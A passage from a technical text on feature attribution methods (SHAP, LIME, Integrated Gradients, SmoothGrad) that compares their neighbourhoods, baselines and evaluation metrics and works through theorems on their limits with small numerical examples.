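SHAP needs values for the features outside $S$, and the formula above draws them independently of those inside it. Lundberg and Lee introduced this as an approximation to their definition of $v(S)$, the conditional expectation $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$, which draws an applicant's missing debt only from people with her income. The two versions agree for every model if the features are independent, but in general they differ. According to Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*,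 the choice of $v$ is often the most consequential one in methods of this kind.

A model that ignores one of two correlated features shows how much they can differ. Let the output be $x_1$ alone, let both features be standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, and let the explained input be $(0.5, 1.5)$. Independent filling gives $x_1$ the whole output of 0.5 and $x_2$ nothing. For the conditional version, the four averages are

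$$v(\varnothing) = 0, \quad v(\{1\}) = 0.5, \quad v(\{2\}) = 0.8 \times 1.5 = 1.2, \quad v(\{1,2\}) = 0.5.$$

The score for $x_1$ is therefore $\tfrac12[(0.5 - 0) + (0.5 - 1.2)] = -0.1$, and the score for $x_2$ is $\tfrac12[(1.2 - 0) + (0.5 - 0.5)] = 0.6$. The only feature the model uses gets a negative score, although its value is above average and the output rises with it everywhere. This happens because someone who knew only $x_2$ would expect an output of 1.2, and learning $x_1$ lowers that expectation to 0.5. The conditional score measures how learning the features' values changes the expected output, not how the model uses them to compute it.

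Independent filling avoids this problem but may run the model on inputs that never occur, such as a large mortgage combined with no income. The model's output on these inputs can be arbitrary, because it was not trained on any such examples. Enouen and Liu therefore prefer conditioning. They credit Frye and co-workers with drawing attention to the problem, and note that Integrated Gradients has it too, because points on a straight line between two real inputs need not resemble real data. Janzing and co-workers defend independent filling on causal grounds, but Enouen and Liu object that this defence covers only what causes the model's output to change, not what causes the outcome in the world.

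A developer who wants to know whether a model uses a feature is asking the narrower causal question, for which independent filling is the safer choice. Conditioning suits questions about how informative a feature is in the population. It excludes implausible inputs but still includes inputs far from the one being explained. When no features are present, it averages over the whole population, so its neighbourhood is as global as that of independent filling.

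### Koenen and Wright's experiments

Koenen and Wright argue that baselines cause most of the disagreement between methods. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will be arrested again, methods often ranked the features differently for the same person. But when they compared each feature's scores across people, most methods other than plain gradients correlated highly. A change of baseline can produce this pattern because, in an additive model, it shifts all of a feature's scores by the same amount. This can reorder the features for one person without changing the correlation across people.

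They then ran simulations with known effects. The outcome was the sum of separate effects of independent features, plus noise, and they trained small ReLU networks to predict it. The methods they compared included gradients, SmoothGrad, Gradient × Input, and both Integrated Gradients and the related but faster DeepLIFT with baselines of zero or the mean. They also tested methods they call Shapley-based, which average Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT scores over a sample of baselines. They evaluated every method on 1,000 test inputs per network.

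| Experiment | Design | Measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | 12 equally strong features, 200 repetitions | Correlation of scores with true effects | Mean-baseline and Shapley-based methods correlated highly; gradients did not |
| Effect size | 12 features, four each with strength 0.1, 0.4 and 1, 200 repetitions | Correlation of scores with true effects | Shapley-based methods did best on weak and moderate effects |
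| Importance | 20 features, 10 of them irrelevant, 500 repetitions | Whether the 10 largest absolute scores belonged to relevant features | Gradients were nearly perfect for linear effects; mean-baseline methods were much weaker |

In the first experiment, zero-baseline methods performed worse when the effects were non-linear and the data were not centred on zero. Using the mean as the baseline corrected this. The networks had fitted the data reasonably well, with an average $R^2$ of 0.91 to 0.92 for linear effects, 0.74 to 0.75 for piecewise linear effects and 0.57 to 0.60 for effects with jumps. A linear regression reached 0.92, 0.47 and 0.23 respectively.

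The gradient failed in the first two experiments because they compared it with each feature's contribution. If an effect is linear, its slope is the same for every input and cannot correlate with a contribution that varies. The experiments therefore show that a slope is a poor substitute for a contribution, but they don't test whether gradients measure slopes well. The reference values were also the effects that generated the data, so a method that correctly described a network's mistake would have scored lower.

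The additive design also limits the conclusion about baselines. In an additive model, complete methods with single-point baselines can differ only by a constant for each feature, and correlation ignores constants. The simulations thus confirm that baselines are enough to cause disagreement, but they can't measure how much of it comes from the path or the order in which features are added. In the loan example, Integrated Gradients and SHAP disagreed even though both used the baseline $(0, 0)$. Koenen and Wright list the lack of interactions and correlated features as a limitation.

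The gradient did better in the importance experiment because a feature's contribution approaches zero when its value is close to the baseline. For a standard normal feature with a slope of 1 and a mean baseline, about 8% of inputs get a score between −0.1 and 0.1. With ten such relevant features, more than half of all inputs have at least one in that range. Small errors in the network can then rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one.

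### Zero at one input and zero everywhere

Enouen and Liu use a simple function to warn against reading a zero score as a sign that the model ignores a feature:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \cos(2\pi x_1) + \sin(2\pi x_2),$$

with both features uniform between −1 and 1. Each term averages zero over the data, so SHAP gives $x_1$ the score $\cos(2\pi x_1)$. At $x_1 = 1/4$ this is zero. The derivative at the same point is $-2\pi \approx -6.3$, the steepest slope that the function has in $x_1$. A zero score means only that $x_1 = 1/4$ contributes as much to the output as an average value of $x_1$ would.

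To find out whether the model uses the feature at all, one has to look at its scores across the data. Enouen and Liu suggest using the variance of these scores, which is 0.5 for $\cos(2\pi x_1)$. If the features are independent, a variance of zero shows that the output does not depend on the feature anywhere in the data. In that case, one can split the output into a mean, an effect for each feature alone and an interaction for each larger group, all uncorrelated with one another. SHAP divides each interaction equally among the features in it. The variance of a feature's scores is then a sum of positive terms, one for each effect that involves the feature, so the effects cannot cancel one another.

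The variance therefore also detects effects that cancel out in an average slope, such as the effect of $x_1$ on the product $x_1x_2$ when each feature is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. SHAP gives $x_1$ the score $x_1x_2/2$, which is 0.5 or −0.5 at every input.

### What a distant comparison captures

Saturation is the main argument for looking far from the input. The function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ has a gradient of zero at $x = 2$, but its slope is 1 between 0 and 1. The average slope from a baseline of 0 to $x = 2$ is therefore 1/2, which Integrated Gradients multiplies by the distance of 2 to get the full change of 1. Similarly, if the baseline for the saturated loan applicant is someone with 80,000 dollars more debt, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole difference in repayment probability to her lower debt, while her gradient missed nearly all of it. Sundararajan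 and colleagues point out that LIME doesn't guarantee this, because its region may not extend beyond the flat part of the function.

A distant comparison also suits the question of why an output differs from the usual one, because the usual case serves as the reference. Completeness then ensures that the attributions account for the whole difference. Sundararajan and colleagues consider completeness valuable wherever people use the output as a number, for example to set insurance premiums from credit data. In their chemistry example, a network predicted whether a molecule would be active against a biological target. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs contributed −3%.

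Such a share still does not measure the effect of removing the feature. With a baseline of $(0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients credits the whole loan to income and none to collateral, even though the applicant could borrow nothing without her collateral. Occlusion measures that effect directly, but its scores add up to twice the loan.

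## One framework: each method as an approximation on its own neighbourhood

Gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME and SHAP grew out of different ideas, but Han and colleagues show that these and four other methods each find the simple model that best approximates $f$ on some set of changed inputs. The methods differ in which changed inputs they use and how they measure the error.

### The approximation problem

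Let $x$ be the explained input and let $\xi$ be a random perturbation with distribution $\mathcal Z$. Together they give a perturbed input $x_\xi$. Some methods add the two, so that $x_\xi = x + \xi$. Others multiply each feature by its entry in $\xi$, written $x \odot \xi$. The explanation is the simple model with the smallest expected loss:

$$g^* = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal Z}\; \ell(f, g, x, \xi).$$

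Here $G$ is a class of simple models. All eight methods use linear models, $g(u) = w^\top u$, and the weights $w$ are the attributions. The loss $\ell$ measures how far $g$ is from $f$ at the perturbed input. Han and colleagues require the expected loss to be zero exactly when $f$ and $g$ agree on every input that $\mathcal Z$ can produce.

Two losses are enough for the eight methods: squared error, $(f - g)^2$, which compares outputs, and gradient matching, $\lVert \nabla f - \nabla g \rVert^2$, which compares slopes. Gradient matching meets the requirement only up to a constant, because adding a constant to a function doesn't change its slopes.

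| Method | Perturbed input | Distribution of $\xi$ | Loss | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | $x + \xi$ | Gaussian, standard deviation $s$ | Squared error | Local |
| SmoothGrad | $x + \xi$ | Gaussian, standard deviation $s$ | Gradient matching | Local |
| Gradient | $x + \xi$ | Gaussian, $s \to 0$ | Gradient matching | Point-wise |
| Integrated Gradients | $\xi x$ | Uniform from 0 to 1 | Gradient matching | Global |
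| Gradient × Input | $\xi x$ | Uniform from $a$ to 1, $a \to 1$ | Gradient matching | Point-wise |
| LIME | $x \odot \xi$ | On-off vectors, weighted by LIME's kernel | Squared error | Local |
| SHAP | $x \odot \xi$ | On-off vectors, weighted by SHAP's kernel | Squared error | Global |
| Occlusion | $x \odot (1 - \xi)$ | One randomly chosen feature is 1, the rest 0 | Squared error | Global |

The last column is not in Han and colleagues' table. They call all eight methods local because each explains a single prediction. Their versions of the multiplicative methods use a zero baseline.

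Some rows fit the framework more loosely than others. SHAP's kernel includes infinite weights, so it is not a true probability distribution. For occlusion, the loss compares the linear model with the drop in output instead of the output itself. For Integrated Gradients, $\xi$ is a single number that multiplies all the features, which keeps the perturbed inputs on the line from zero to $x$. A separate random multiplier for each feature would spread them over a box, and the scores for the loan of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ would be 0.83 and 0.5 instead of 1 and 0.

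The framework can also describe methods that are not in the table, since anyone can choose a new class of simple models, distribution, loss or way of combining $x$ with $\xi$. The neighbourhood need not depend on geometric distance. Sarpong and Commey cite MAPLE, which fits a linear model to training points and weights them using the structure of an ensemble of decision trees. They conclude that locality is a modelling assumption about which inputs should stand in for nearby alternatives.

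### SmoothGrad and its limit

The row for SmoothGrad follows from a short calculation. The slope of a linear model is $w$ everywhere, so under Gaussian noise the expected gradient-matching loss is

$$L(w) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla f(x + \xi) - w \rVert^2.$$

This is a quadratic in $w$ with a single minimum, where its derivative is zero:

$$-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x+\xi) - w\big] = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w = \mathbb{E}\,\nabla f(x + \xi).$$

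The best weights are the average gradient over the noisy inputs, which is SmoothGrad's expected score. With a finite sample of $n$ perturbations, the best weights are the average of the $n$ gradients, so the two procedures return identical scores if they use the same sample.

Now let the noise shrink. If the gradient changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance, then

$$\lVert w - \nabla f(x) \rVert \;\le\; M\,\mathbb{E}\lVert \xi \rVert \;\le\; M s \sqrt{d},$$

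where $d$ is the number of features. The right side goes to zero with $s$, so SmoothGrad's score tends to the plain gradient. For the cubic $x - x^3$ at 0, the score is $1 - 3s^2$ and tends to the derivative of 1.

Integrated Gradients works the same way, except that we take the derivative with respect to the multipliers. By the chain rule, the slope with respect to the multiplier of feature $i$ is $x_i$ times the slope with respect to the feature. The best weight is therefore $x_i$ times the average slope on the line. Restricting the multipliers to values just below 1 leaves only the slope at $x$, which gives Gradient × Input.

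### Model recovery

Han and colleagues propose a test, which they call model recovery, for choosing among the methods. If the model $f$ is simple enough to belong to $G$, a method should be able to return $f$ exactly for at least one distribution of the type of noise the method uses.

For a linear model $f(x) = w_f^\top x$ with continuous features, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return $w_f$ and pass, while the other five methods return $w_f \odot x$ and fail. In the linear loan model, the first three give income its slope of 0.01. The other five multiply that slope by the applicant's income in thousands of dollars, which is 30, to get 0.30.

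The five methods fail because their linear model takes the multipliers as its input, while $f$ takes the perturbed features. Han and colleagues criticise LIME for this mismatch, which they say is not true function approximation, although five rows of their own table rely on it. They propose giving both models the perturbed features. Integrated Gradients then returns the average slope on the line, without multiplying it by the feature's value.

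The repair does not always work for on-off perturbations. Take $f(x) = \sin(\pi x)$ at $x = 1$, and let $G$ contain the functions $\sin(wx)$. Switching the feature off moves $x$ from 1 to 0, and $f$ is 0 at both points. A model that always outputs 0 fits them perfectly, so the method cannot recover $f$. For continuous features, Han and colleagues therefore recommend additive noise or the repaired forms of Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input. They recommend on-off methods for binary features, and find none of the eight methods suitable for features with several discrete values.

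Model recovery is a reasonable requirement for a method meant to report slopes, but a score of 0.30 is not an error if the aim is to know how much income contributes relative to an income of zero. The test also can't show how wide a neighbourhood should be, because a linear model has the same slopes at every distance. Han and colleagues leave the width to the user.

Their experiments used two datasets: 2,938 records of life expectancy by country and year, with 20 features, and 9,871 applications for home-equity credit, with 24 features. On each they trained a linear or logistic regression and three small neural networks, and explained 100 test inputs per model. They computed seven of the methods both with a standard software package and by solving the approximation problem directly, and the two versions of each method gave very similar scores. The methods fell into two groups, with the gradient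 and SmoothGrad in one and LIME, SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input in the other. On the regressions, only the first group recovered the model's weights.

These groups reflect whether a method measures slopes or contributions, rather than how large a neighbourhood it uses. Gradient × Input uses only the slope at the explained input, yet its scores resembled those of SHAP. The networks may also have been nearly linear, in which case the size of the neighbourhood would make little difference. On the credit data, the networks reached an accuracy of 0.75, against 0.74 for logistic regression, and on life expectancy their squared error was only about 17% below that of linear regression.

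### Methods outside the framework

Han and colleagues exclude several well-known methods, for three reasons.

- DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation replace the chain rule with rules of their own as they pass scores back through a network. Two networks that compute the same function can then receive different attributions. An approximation of $f$ cannot behave like this, because it depends only on the function and not on how the network computes it.
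- Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet, which also change the backward pass, can produce attributions that hardly depend on the model. Han and colleagues put Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and FullGrad in the same group, because these rely on gradients of the scores that a classifier computes before its final softmax. Adding the same function to all of these scores changes their gradients but not the predicted probabilities. This objection is weaker than the others, since it applies equally to a plain gradient of such a score, which the framework includes.
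- Saliency maps that show absolute values lose the sign. For $f(x) = -x$ the attribution is +1, and the linear model with that weight is wrong everywhere except at zero.

Exclusion does not make a method useless. It means that no choice of neighbourhood and valid loss explains what the method's scores approximate.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

An explanation that fits one neighbourhood may fit another badly. Han and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let $\mathcal X$ be the set of all possible inputs, and write $\ell_u(f, g)$ for the loss at an input $u$. The distance between the model and the class of simple models is

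$$d(f, G) = \min_{g \in G}\; \max_{u \in \mathcal X}\; \ell_u(f, g).$$

We compute it by finding the largest loss that each simple model has anywhere and taking the smallest of these values. It is zero if $f$ belongs to $G$.

Suppose that an explanation $g^*$ has a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere in a neighbourhood $\mathcal Z_1$ of $x$. The theorem states that there is another neighbourhood $\mathcal Z_2$ of $x$ in which the largest loss of $g^*$ is at least $d(f, G)$. The proof constructs it:

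1. Find the input $u^*$ at which $g^*$ has its largest loss.
2. Let $\mathcal Z_2$ be the uniform distribution on the straight line from $x$ to $u^*$.
3. The line includes $u^*$, so the largest loss on $\mathcal Z_2$ equals the largest loss anywhere.
4. The explanation $g^*$ is one of the models in $G$, so its largest loss cannot be smaller than the minimum over all of them.

In symbols,

$$\max_{u \in \mathcal Z_2} \ell_u(f, g^*) = \ell_{u^*}(f, g^*) = \max_{u \in \mathcal X} \ell_u(f, g^*) \;\ge\; d(f, G).$$

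For the cubic, suppose the inputs range from −2 to 2 and the loss is squared error. The derivative at 0 gives the explanation $g^*(u) = u$, whose loss is at most 0.000001 between −0.1 and 0.1. Its loss is largest at $u^* = 2$ (and equally at −2). At 2 it predicts 2 but the cubic's output is −6, a loss of 64. The line that minimises the largest loss is $-2u$, which misses the cubic by at most 2, so $d(f, G) = 4$. The theorem therefore guarantees that $g^*$ has a loss of at least 4 somewhere between 0 and 2, and the actual maximum is 64.

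The theorem shows that a bad neighbourhood exists, but not that anyone needs that neighbourhood. A gradient might correctly describe the effect of every pay rise the loan applicant could realistically get and fail only at an income of ten million dollars. The theorem would still hold, but the failure would not matter to her.

It also does not establish a trade-off between fitting well nearby and fitting well far away. The proof uses neither $\varepsilon$ nor $\mathcal Z_1$, so the same lower bound applies to every linear model, including those that fit badly near $x$. For the cubic, even the line $-2u$ has a loss of 4 at some inputs.

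The theorem is also limited because it concerns the largest loss, while the methods minimise the average loss. On the line from 0 to 2, the gradient's average loss for the cubic is 9.1. If a model departs from its linear approximation only in a very short interval, the largest loss could be high while the average is close to zero.

Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile without specifying a neighbourhood. The formula for SmoothGrad supports this more directly than the theorem does, because for the cubic it gives a different best slope at every width.

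### The distribution of interest

Most attribution methods have their neighbourhood built in. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, instead make it an explicit argument of the score, which they call the distribution of interest, $P$. The influence of feature $i$ is its average derivative over that distribution:

$$\chi_i(f, P) = \int \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(u)\,P(u)\,du.$$

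If $P$ contains only the explained input, the influence is the gradient. If $P$ contains all pictures of cats, the influence describes how the model treats cats in general. If $P$ is uniform on the line from a baseline to the explained input, the influence is Integrated Gradients before it is multiplied by the feature's displacement from the baseline.

They prove that this is the only measure that meets three conditions. First, in a linear model, each feature's influence is its coefficient. Second, if two models have the same derivative with respect to a feature everywhere in $P$, the feature has the same influence in both. Third, if $P$ is a mixture of distributions, a feature's influence under $P$ is the same mixture of its influences under those distributions.

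The proof starts with a distribution that contains a single point $a$. It uses a linear model whose coefficient for feature $i$ equals the derivative of $f$ with respect to that feature at $a$. The first condition says that the feature's influence in the linear model is this coefficient. The second condition gives the feature the same influence in $f$, because $f$ and the linear model have the same derivative with respect to it at $a$, the only point in the distribution. Any $P$ is a mixture of single points, so the third condition turns these influences into the average in the formula.

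The average derivative also minimises the gradient-matching loss over $P$, by the same calculation as for SmoothGrad. The measure of Leino and colleagues therefore covers the gradient-based part of Han and colleagues' framework, apart from the multiplication by the input, but not LIME, SHAP or occlusion. Leino and colleagues' first condition is the model-recovery test for linear models, and it rules out contributions in the same way. They see no reason why a measure of influence should satisfy completeness, and they expect influence and contribution to suit different applications.

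Their experiments suggest that a wide distribution, such as one covering all images of a class, can summarise a unit that plays the same role in every image, but not a pixel whose role changes from image to image. They switched off internal units of the image classifier VGG16 in order of influence. Ranking the units by their average influence over all images of a class was almost as effective as ranking them separately for each image. The same was not true of pixels ranked by Integrated Gradients, presumably because an object appears in different places in different images.

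To explain a single prediction, the distribution must depend on the input $x$. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) writes this distribution as $\mathcal D(x)$. A Gaussian around $x$ gives SmoothGrad. For its analysis of the language model BERT, the paper uses a distribution along the straight line from a baseline to $x$.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, go further and make the choice of weights over inputs the whole of the method. They consider methods that are linear in the model and whose scores converge whenever the models' outputs converge uniformly. Every such method, for continuous models on a bounded range of inputs, has the form

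$$\phi(x, f)_j = \int f(u)\,d\mu_{j,x}(u),$$

where $\mu_{j,x}$ assigns positive or negative weight to each region of inputs. Choosing an attribution method then means choosing these weights. They remark that no choice is best for all models in general, so one has to judge it on a specified class of models.

This result does not cover the gradient. If the ripples in $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ shrank toward zero in both height and width, the outputs would converge to $x$, but the derivatives need not converge to 1. Unlike a derivative at a point, a score that depends on outputs over a region of finite width can be stable against such ripples.

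### Tests of attributions have neighbourhoods too

Researchers often test an attribution by changing the input and checking whether the output responds as the scores predict. Their choice of changes influences which method performs best.

Han and colleagues showed this by changing the features with the smallest attributions. If a method correctly identifies unimportant features, changing them should hardly affect the prediction. LIME, SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best when they set the features to zero, while the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when they added Gaussian noise.

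Han and colleagues present this as an illustration of the no-free-lunch theorem, but a linear model would produce the same pattern. Setting a feature to zero changes a linear model's output by the feature's contribution, $w_i x_i$, while adding noise changes it by $w_i$ times the noise. The zeroing test therefore favours contributions and the noise test favours slopes, however large the changes are. They report consistent results across all their models, including a linear regression, to which the theorem does not apply.

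To isolate the effect of distance, one has to compare slopes with slopes. The infidelity measure of Yeh and colleagues makes this possible. For an attribution $\Phi$ and a random perturbation $I$ that is subtracted from the input, it is

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top \Phi - \Delta_I\big)^2\Big], \qquad \Delta_I = f(x) - f(x - I).$$

The product $I^\top\Phi$ is the change in output that the attribution predicts, and $\Delta_I$ is the actual change. Lower values are better. The person running the test chooses the distribution of $I$, which may be small noise, the removal of some features, or a move all the way to a baseline.

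Setting the derivative with respect to $\Phi$ to zero gives the best attribution for that distribution:

$$\Phi^* = \big(\mathbb{E}[I I^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[I\,\Delta_I].$$

The inverse exists if the perturbations vary in every direction. This is the least-squares slope of a linear fit that passes through the explained point. This slope is close to the gradient for small perturbations, but curvature matters for larger ones. For the cubic at 0, the actual change is $I - I^3$, and the formula becomes

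$$\Phi^* = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[I^4]}{\mathbb{E}[I^2]}.$$

Gaussian noise gives $1 - 3s^2$, which is SmoothGrad's expected score at the same width. Steps of 2 in either direction give −3, the average slope between 0 and a baseline at −2 or +2. The table shows the infidelity of three slopes under three tests.

| Slope tested | Gaussian noise, $s = 0.1$ | Gaussian noise, $s = 1$ | Steps of ±2 |
|---|---|---|---|
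| +1 (gradient) | 0.000015 | 15 | 64 |
| −2 (SmoothGrad, $s = 1$) | 0.088 | 6 | 4 |
| −3 (average slope from a baseline at ±2) | 0.158 | 7 | 0 |

Each slope wins the test whose scale matches its own. The reason is that any attribution's infidelity splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi) = \mathrm{INFD}(\Phi^*) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(I^\top(\Phi - \Phi^*)\big)^2\Big].$$

The first part is the smallest error any linear explanation can have on these perturbations. The second part grows with the difference between the attribution and the best one, so it is zero for a method that minimises squared error over the same perturbations. For $s = 1$, the first part is 6, and the gradient's second part is $3^2 = 9$ because its slope differs from the best slope by 3.

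A method can share a metric's neighbourhood and still not minimise that metric, because the method's loss also matters. If the noise is uniform instead of Gaussian, the average derivative differs from the least-squares slope, so SmoothGrad would not minimise infidelity even on its own perturbations.

Yeh and colleagues also bound the gradient's infidelity. If the second derivatives have size at most $L$, the gradient's error for a perturbation $I$ is at most $L\lVert I\rVert^2/2$, so its infidelity is at most $L^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert I\rVert^4/4$. (They give the looser constant 1/2 instead of 1/4.) Doubling the size of the perturbations multiplies the infidelity bound by 16, so a gradient that does well on small perturbations may do badly on slightly larger ones.

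In 2019, Yeh and colleagues removed random square patches from images and compared existing methods with the attribution that minimises infidelity for such patches. On handwritten digits, Integrated Gradients had an infidelity of 1.88, SHAP 1.20 and the optimised attribution 0.46. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the figures were 16.03, 5.78 and 2.27. Yeh and colleagues say they expected this result, because the optimised attribution was designed for the test. When they used SHAP's own perturbations instead, SHAP had the lowest infidelity.

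A good score is therefore informative only if the perturbations match what the user wants to know. In another of their experiments, each image had a picture of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. One classifier relied on the picture and another on the caption, and sixteen people had to tell from the attributions which half a classifier used. They were right 88% of the time with the attribution optimised for removing one half or the other, 53% with Integrated Gradients and 47% with the gradient, compared with 50% for guessing. The study is small, but the test perturbation was exactly the change that the participants were asked about.

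Recent papers still use the name "infidelity" for tests at very different scales. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a variant of Integrated Gradients, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 and treats the result as a measure of local faithfulness. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) replaces square patches of the image with random values between −1 and 1, and restricts its conclusions to that protocol because any choice of perturbations biases the evaluation. A method with a lower infidelity score in one paper is therefore not necessarily more faithful than a method with a higher score in the other.

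Rescaling can hide further differences. Both Yeh and colleagues and *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* multiply each attribution by the factor that gives it the lowest infidelity before they compare methods. This helps when methods report scores in different units. With a single feature, however, if the factor could be negative, every non-zero slope would have the same infidelity, so the test could not distinguish the cubic's slope of +1 from its slope of −3.

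## What an attribution at one scale can show about another

People often compute an attribution on one neighbourhood and use it to answer a question about another. A bank might compare an applicant with all its past customers, find a negative score for her income, and then advise her on what a $5,000 pay rise would do. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a medical study in which Liu and co-workers used Shapley values to examine which entry requirements a cancer trial could drop. Liu and co-workers took values close to zero to mean that a requirement "had no effect" on the hazard ratio, a measure of how the treatment changes patients' risk of dying. Such conclusions are sound only if one knows more about the model.

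### The inference as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the inference as a hypothesis test. The user knows the input $x$, the baseline $\mu$ and the attribution. She wants to know how the output responds when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ in either direction and the other features stay fixed. Her null hypothesis is that the model belongs to a set $\mathcal F^{(0)}$, for example the models whose output rises with income over this range. The alternative is another set $\mathcal F^{(1)}$, such as the models whose output falls. She may use any rule $h$ that turns the attribution into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

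$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal F^{(0)}} \big[1 - h(\Phi(f,\mu,x))\big], \qquad \mathrm{Sens}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal F^{(1)}} h(\Phi(f,\mu,x)).$$

The specificity is the lowest probability, over all models in $\mathcal F^{(0)}$, that she correctly keeps the null hypothesis. The sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models in $\mathcal F^{(1)}$, that she correctly rejects it. A perfect rule scores 1 on both. Someone who ignores the attribution and guesses at random, rejecting with probability $\tau$, has a specificity of $1 - \tau$ and a sensitivity of $\tau$, which add up to 1.

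### The impossibility theorem

The theorem is about methods that are both complete and linear. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model:

$$\Phi(f, \mu, x)_j = \Phi(f_j, \mu_j, x_j),$$

where $\mu_j$ is the baseline distribution of feature $j$. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have this property. Together with completeness, it leaves a method no freedom on additive models, because the score has to be $f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E} f_j(X_j)$.

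Bilodeau and colleagues make two assumptions:

- The baseline gives some probability to values of feature $j$ outside the interval from $x_j - \delta$ to $x_j + \delta$. If the baseline is the training data, one example outside the interval is enough.
- The class of possible models contains every function that behaves in the chosen way inside the interval and is piecewise linear outside it. Large enough ReLU networks can reproduce any piecewise linear function.

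Now choose any two behaviours inside the interval, however different, and let $\mathcal F^{(0)}$ and $\mathcal F^{(1)}$ be the models that show them. The theorem states that for every complete and linear method and every rule $h$,

$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) \le 1 - \mathrm{Sens}(h).$$

In the worst case, the attribution is therefore no more use than random guessing.

The proof builds a model with the desired behaviour near $x$ and any score we like. In a slightly simplified version with one feature, the steps are:

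1. Take the desired behaviour $g$ inside the interval and continue it as a constant on both sides. Call this function $f_{\text{flat}}$.
2. Suppose the baseline reaches beyond $x + \delta$. Add $\beta\,(t - x - \delta)$ to the output at every $t$ beyond that point. (If the baseline lies only on the other side, tilt that side instead.)
3. Let $m = \mathbb{E}[\max(X - x - \delta,\, 0)]$, which is positive. The tilt raises the average output on the baseline by $\beta m$ and leaves the output inside the interval alone.
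4. The score is now $g(x) - \mathbb{E} f_{\text{flat}}(X) - \beta m$. To make it equal to any chosen number $\phi$, set

$$\beta = \frac{g(x) - \mathbb{E} f_{\text{flat}}(X) - \phi}{m}.$$

For example, let $x = 0$ and $\delta = 1$, with a single baseline point at 3. A model that rises with slope 1 between −1 and 1 and then falls with slope 1/2 outputs 0 at both 0 and 3, so its score is 0. Its mirror image, which falls and then rises, also scores 0. If the first model is left unchanged between −1 and 1 but falls with slope 3 beyond 1, its score becomes 5, and if it rises with slope 2 there, its score becomes −5.

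The theorem follows from the two models in which the feature scores 0. Any rule rejects with some probability $p$ when the score is 0. The rising model then limits the specificity to $1 - p$, and the falling model limits the sensitivity to $p$. The full list of scores doesn't help either, because both models can ignore any other features, which then score 0 in both.

The interval can be arbitrarily narrow, as long as the baseline extends outside it. The result is also more specific than the no-free-lunch theorem of Han and colleagues, which guarantees a poor fit in some neighbourhood, but not necessarily in the one the user asked about.

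The theorem does not quite cover the trial example, because it concerns continuous features and a trial either applies an entry requirement or drops it. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to extend to discrete features with more than a few values. A Shapley value of zero can still mislead if the requirements interact. Suppose a trial has only two requirements, and dropping the first raises the hazard ratio by 0.1 when the second is in force and lowers it by 0.1 when it isn't. The first requirement then has a Shapley value of zero, although dropping it always changes the hazard ratio.

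### What the gradient can show

The gradient is linear but not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues compare it with complete methods on the task of telling whether a model's output changes by at most $\delta\varepsilon/2$ or by more than $\delta\varepsilon$ when a feature moves by up to $\delta$. They state that for every $\varepsilon$ there is a $\delta$ at which a rule based on the gradient is always right. For small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, no rule based on a complete and linear method beats random guessing.

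The claim about the gradient needs a further condition, because the proof lets $\delta$ depend on the model, while a test must use one $\delta$ for the whole class. If the class contains all piecewise linear functions, no $\delta$ works. For any $\delta$, some model is flat around $x$ but starts to rise steeply at a distance of $\delta/100$, so its gradient at $x$ is zero, like that of a constant function.

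A limit on curvature is enough to fix this. Suppose the second derivative of every model in the class is at most $M$ in size, and let $\delta = \varepsilon/(2M)$. The bound on the gap between the secant slope and the derivative then implies that the derivative is at most $3\varepsilon/4$ in size for every model in the null hypothesis and larger for every model in the alternative. Comparing the size of the gradient with $3\varepsilon/4$ therefore always distinguishes the two hypotheses.

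Complete methods can still fail under this condition. One example has $M = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.1$, with input 0 and baseline 1. The function $0.2t - 0.2t^2$ is 0 at both points, so the feature's score is 0, the same as in a model that always outputs 0. Moving from 0 to −0.1 changes the first model's output by 0.022 but does not change the constant model's output. The gradients at 0 are 0.2 and 0 respectively, on either side of the threshold of 0.15.

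### How typical the bad cases are

In the theorem, specificity and sensitivity depend on the single worst model, which training might never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues defend this standard by comparing it to ordinary statistical tests, where a significance level of 5% has to hold for every model in the null hypothesis. They add that their proof yields uncountably many counterexamples, all of them simple. These arguments justify the worst-case standard but do not show how often attributions are misleading in practice.

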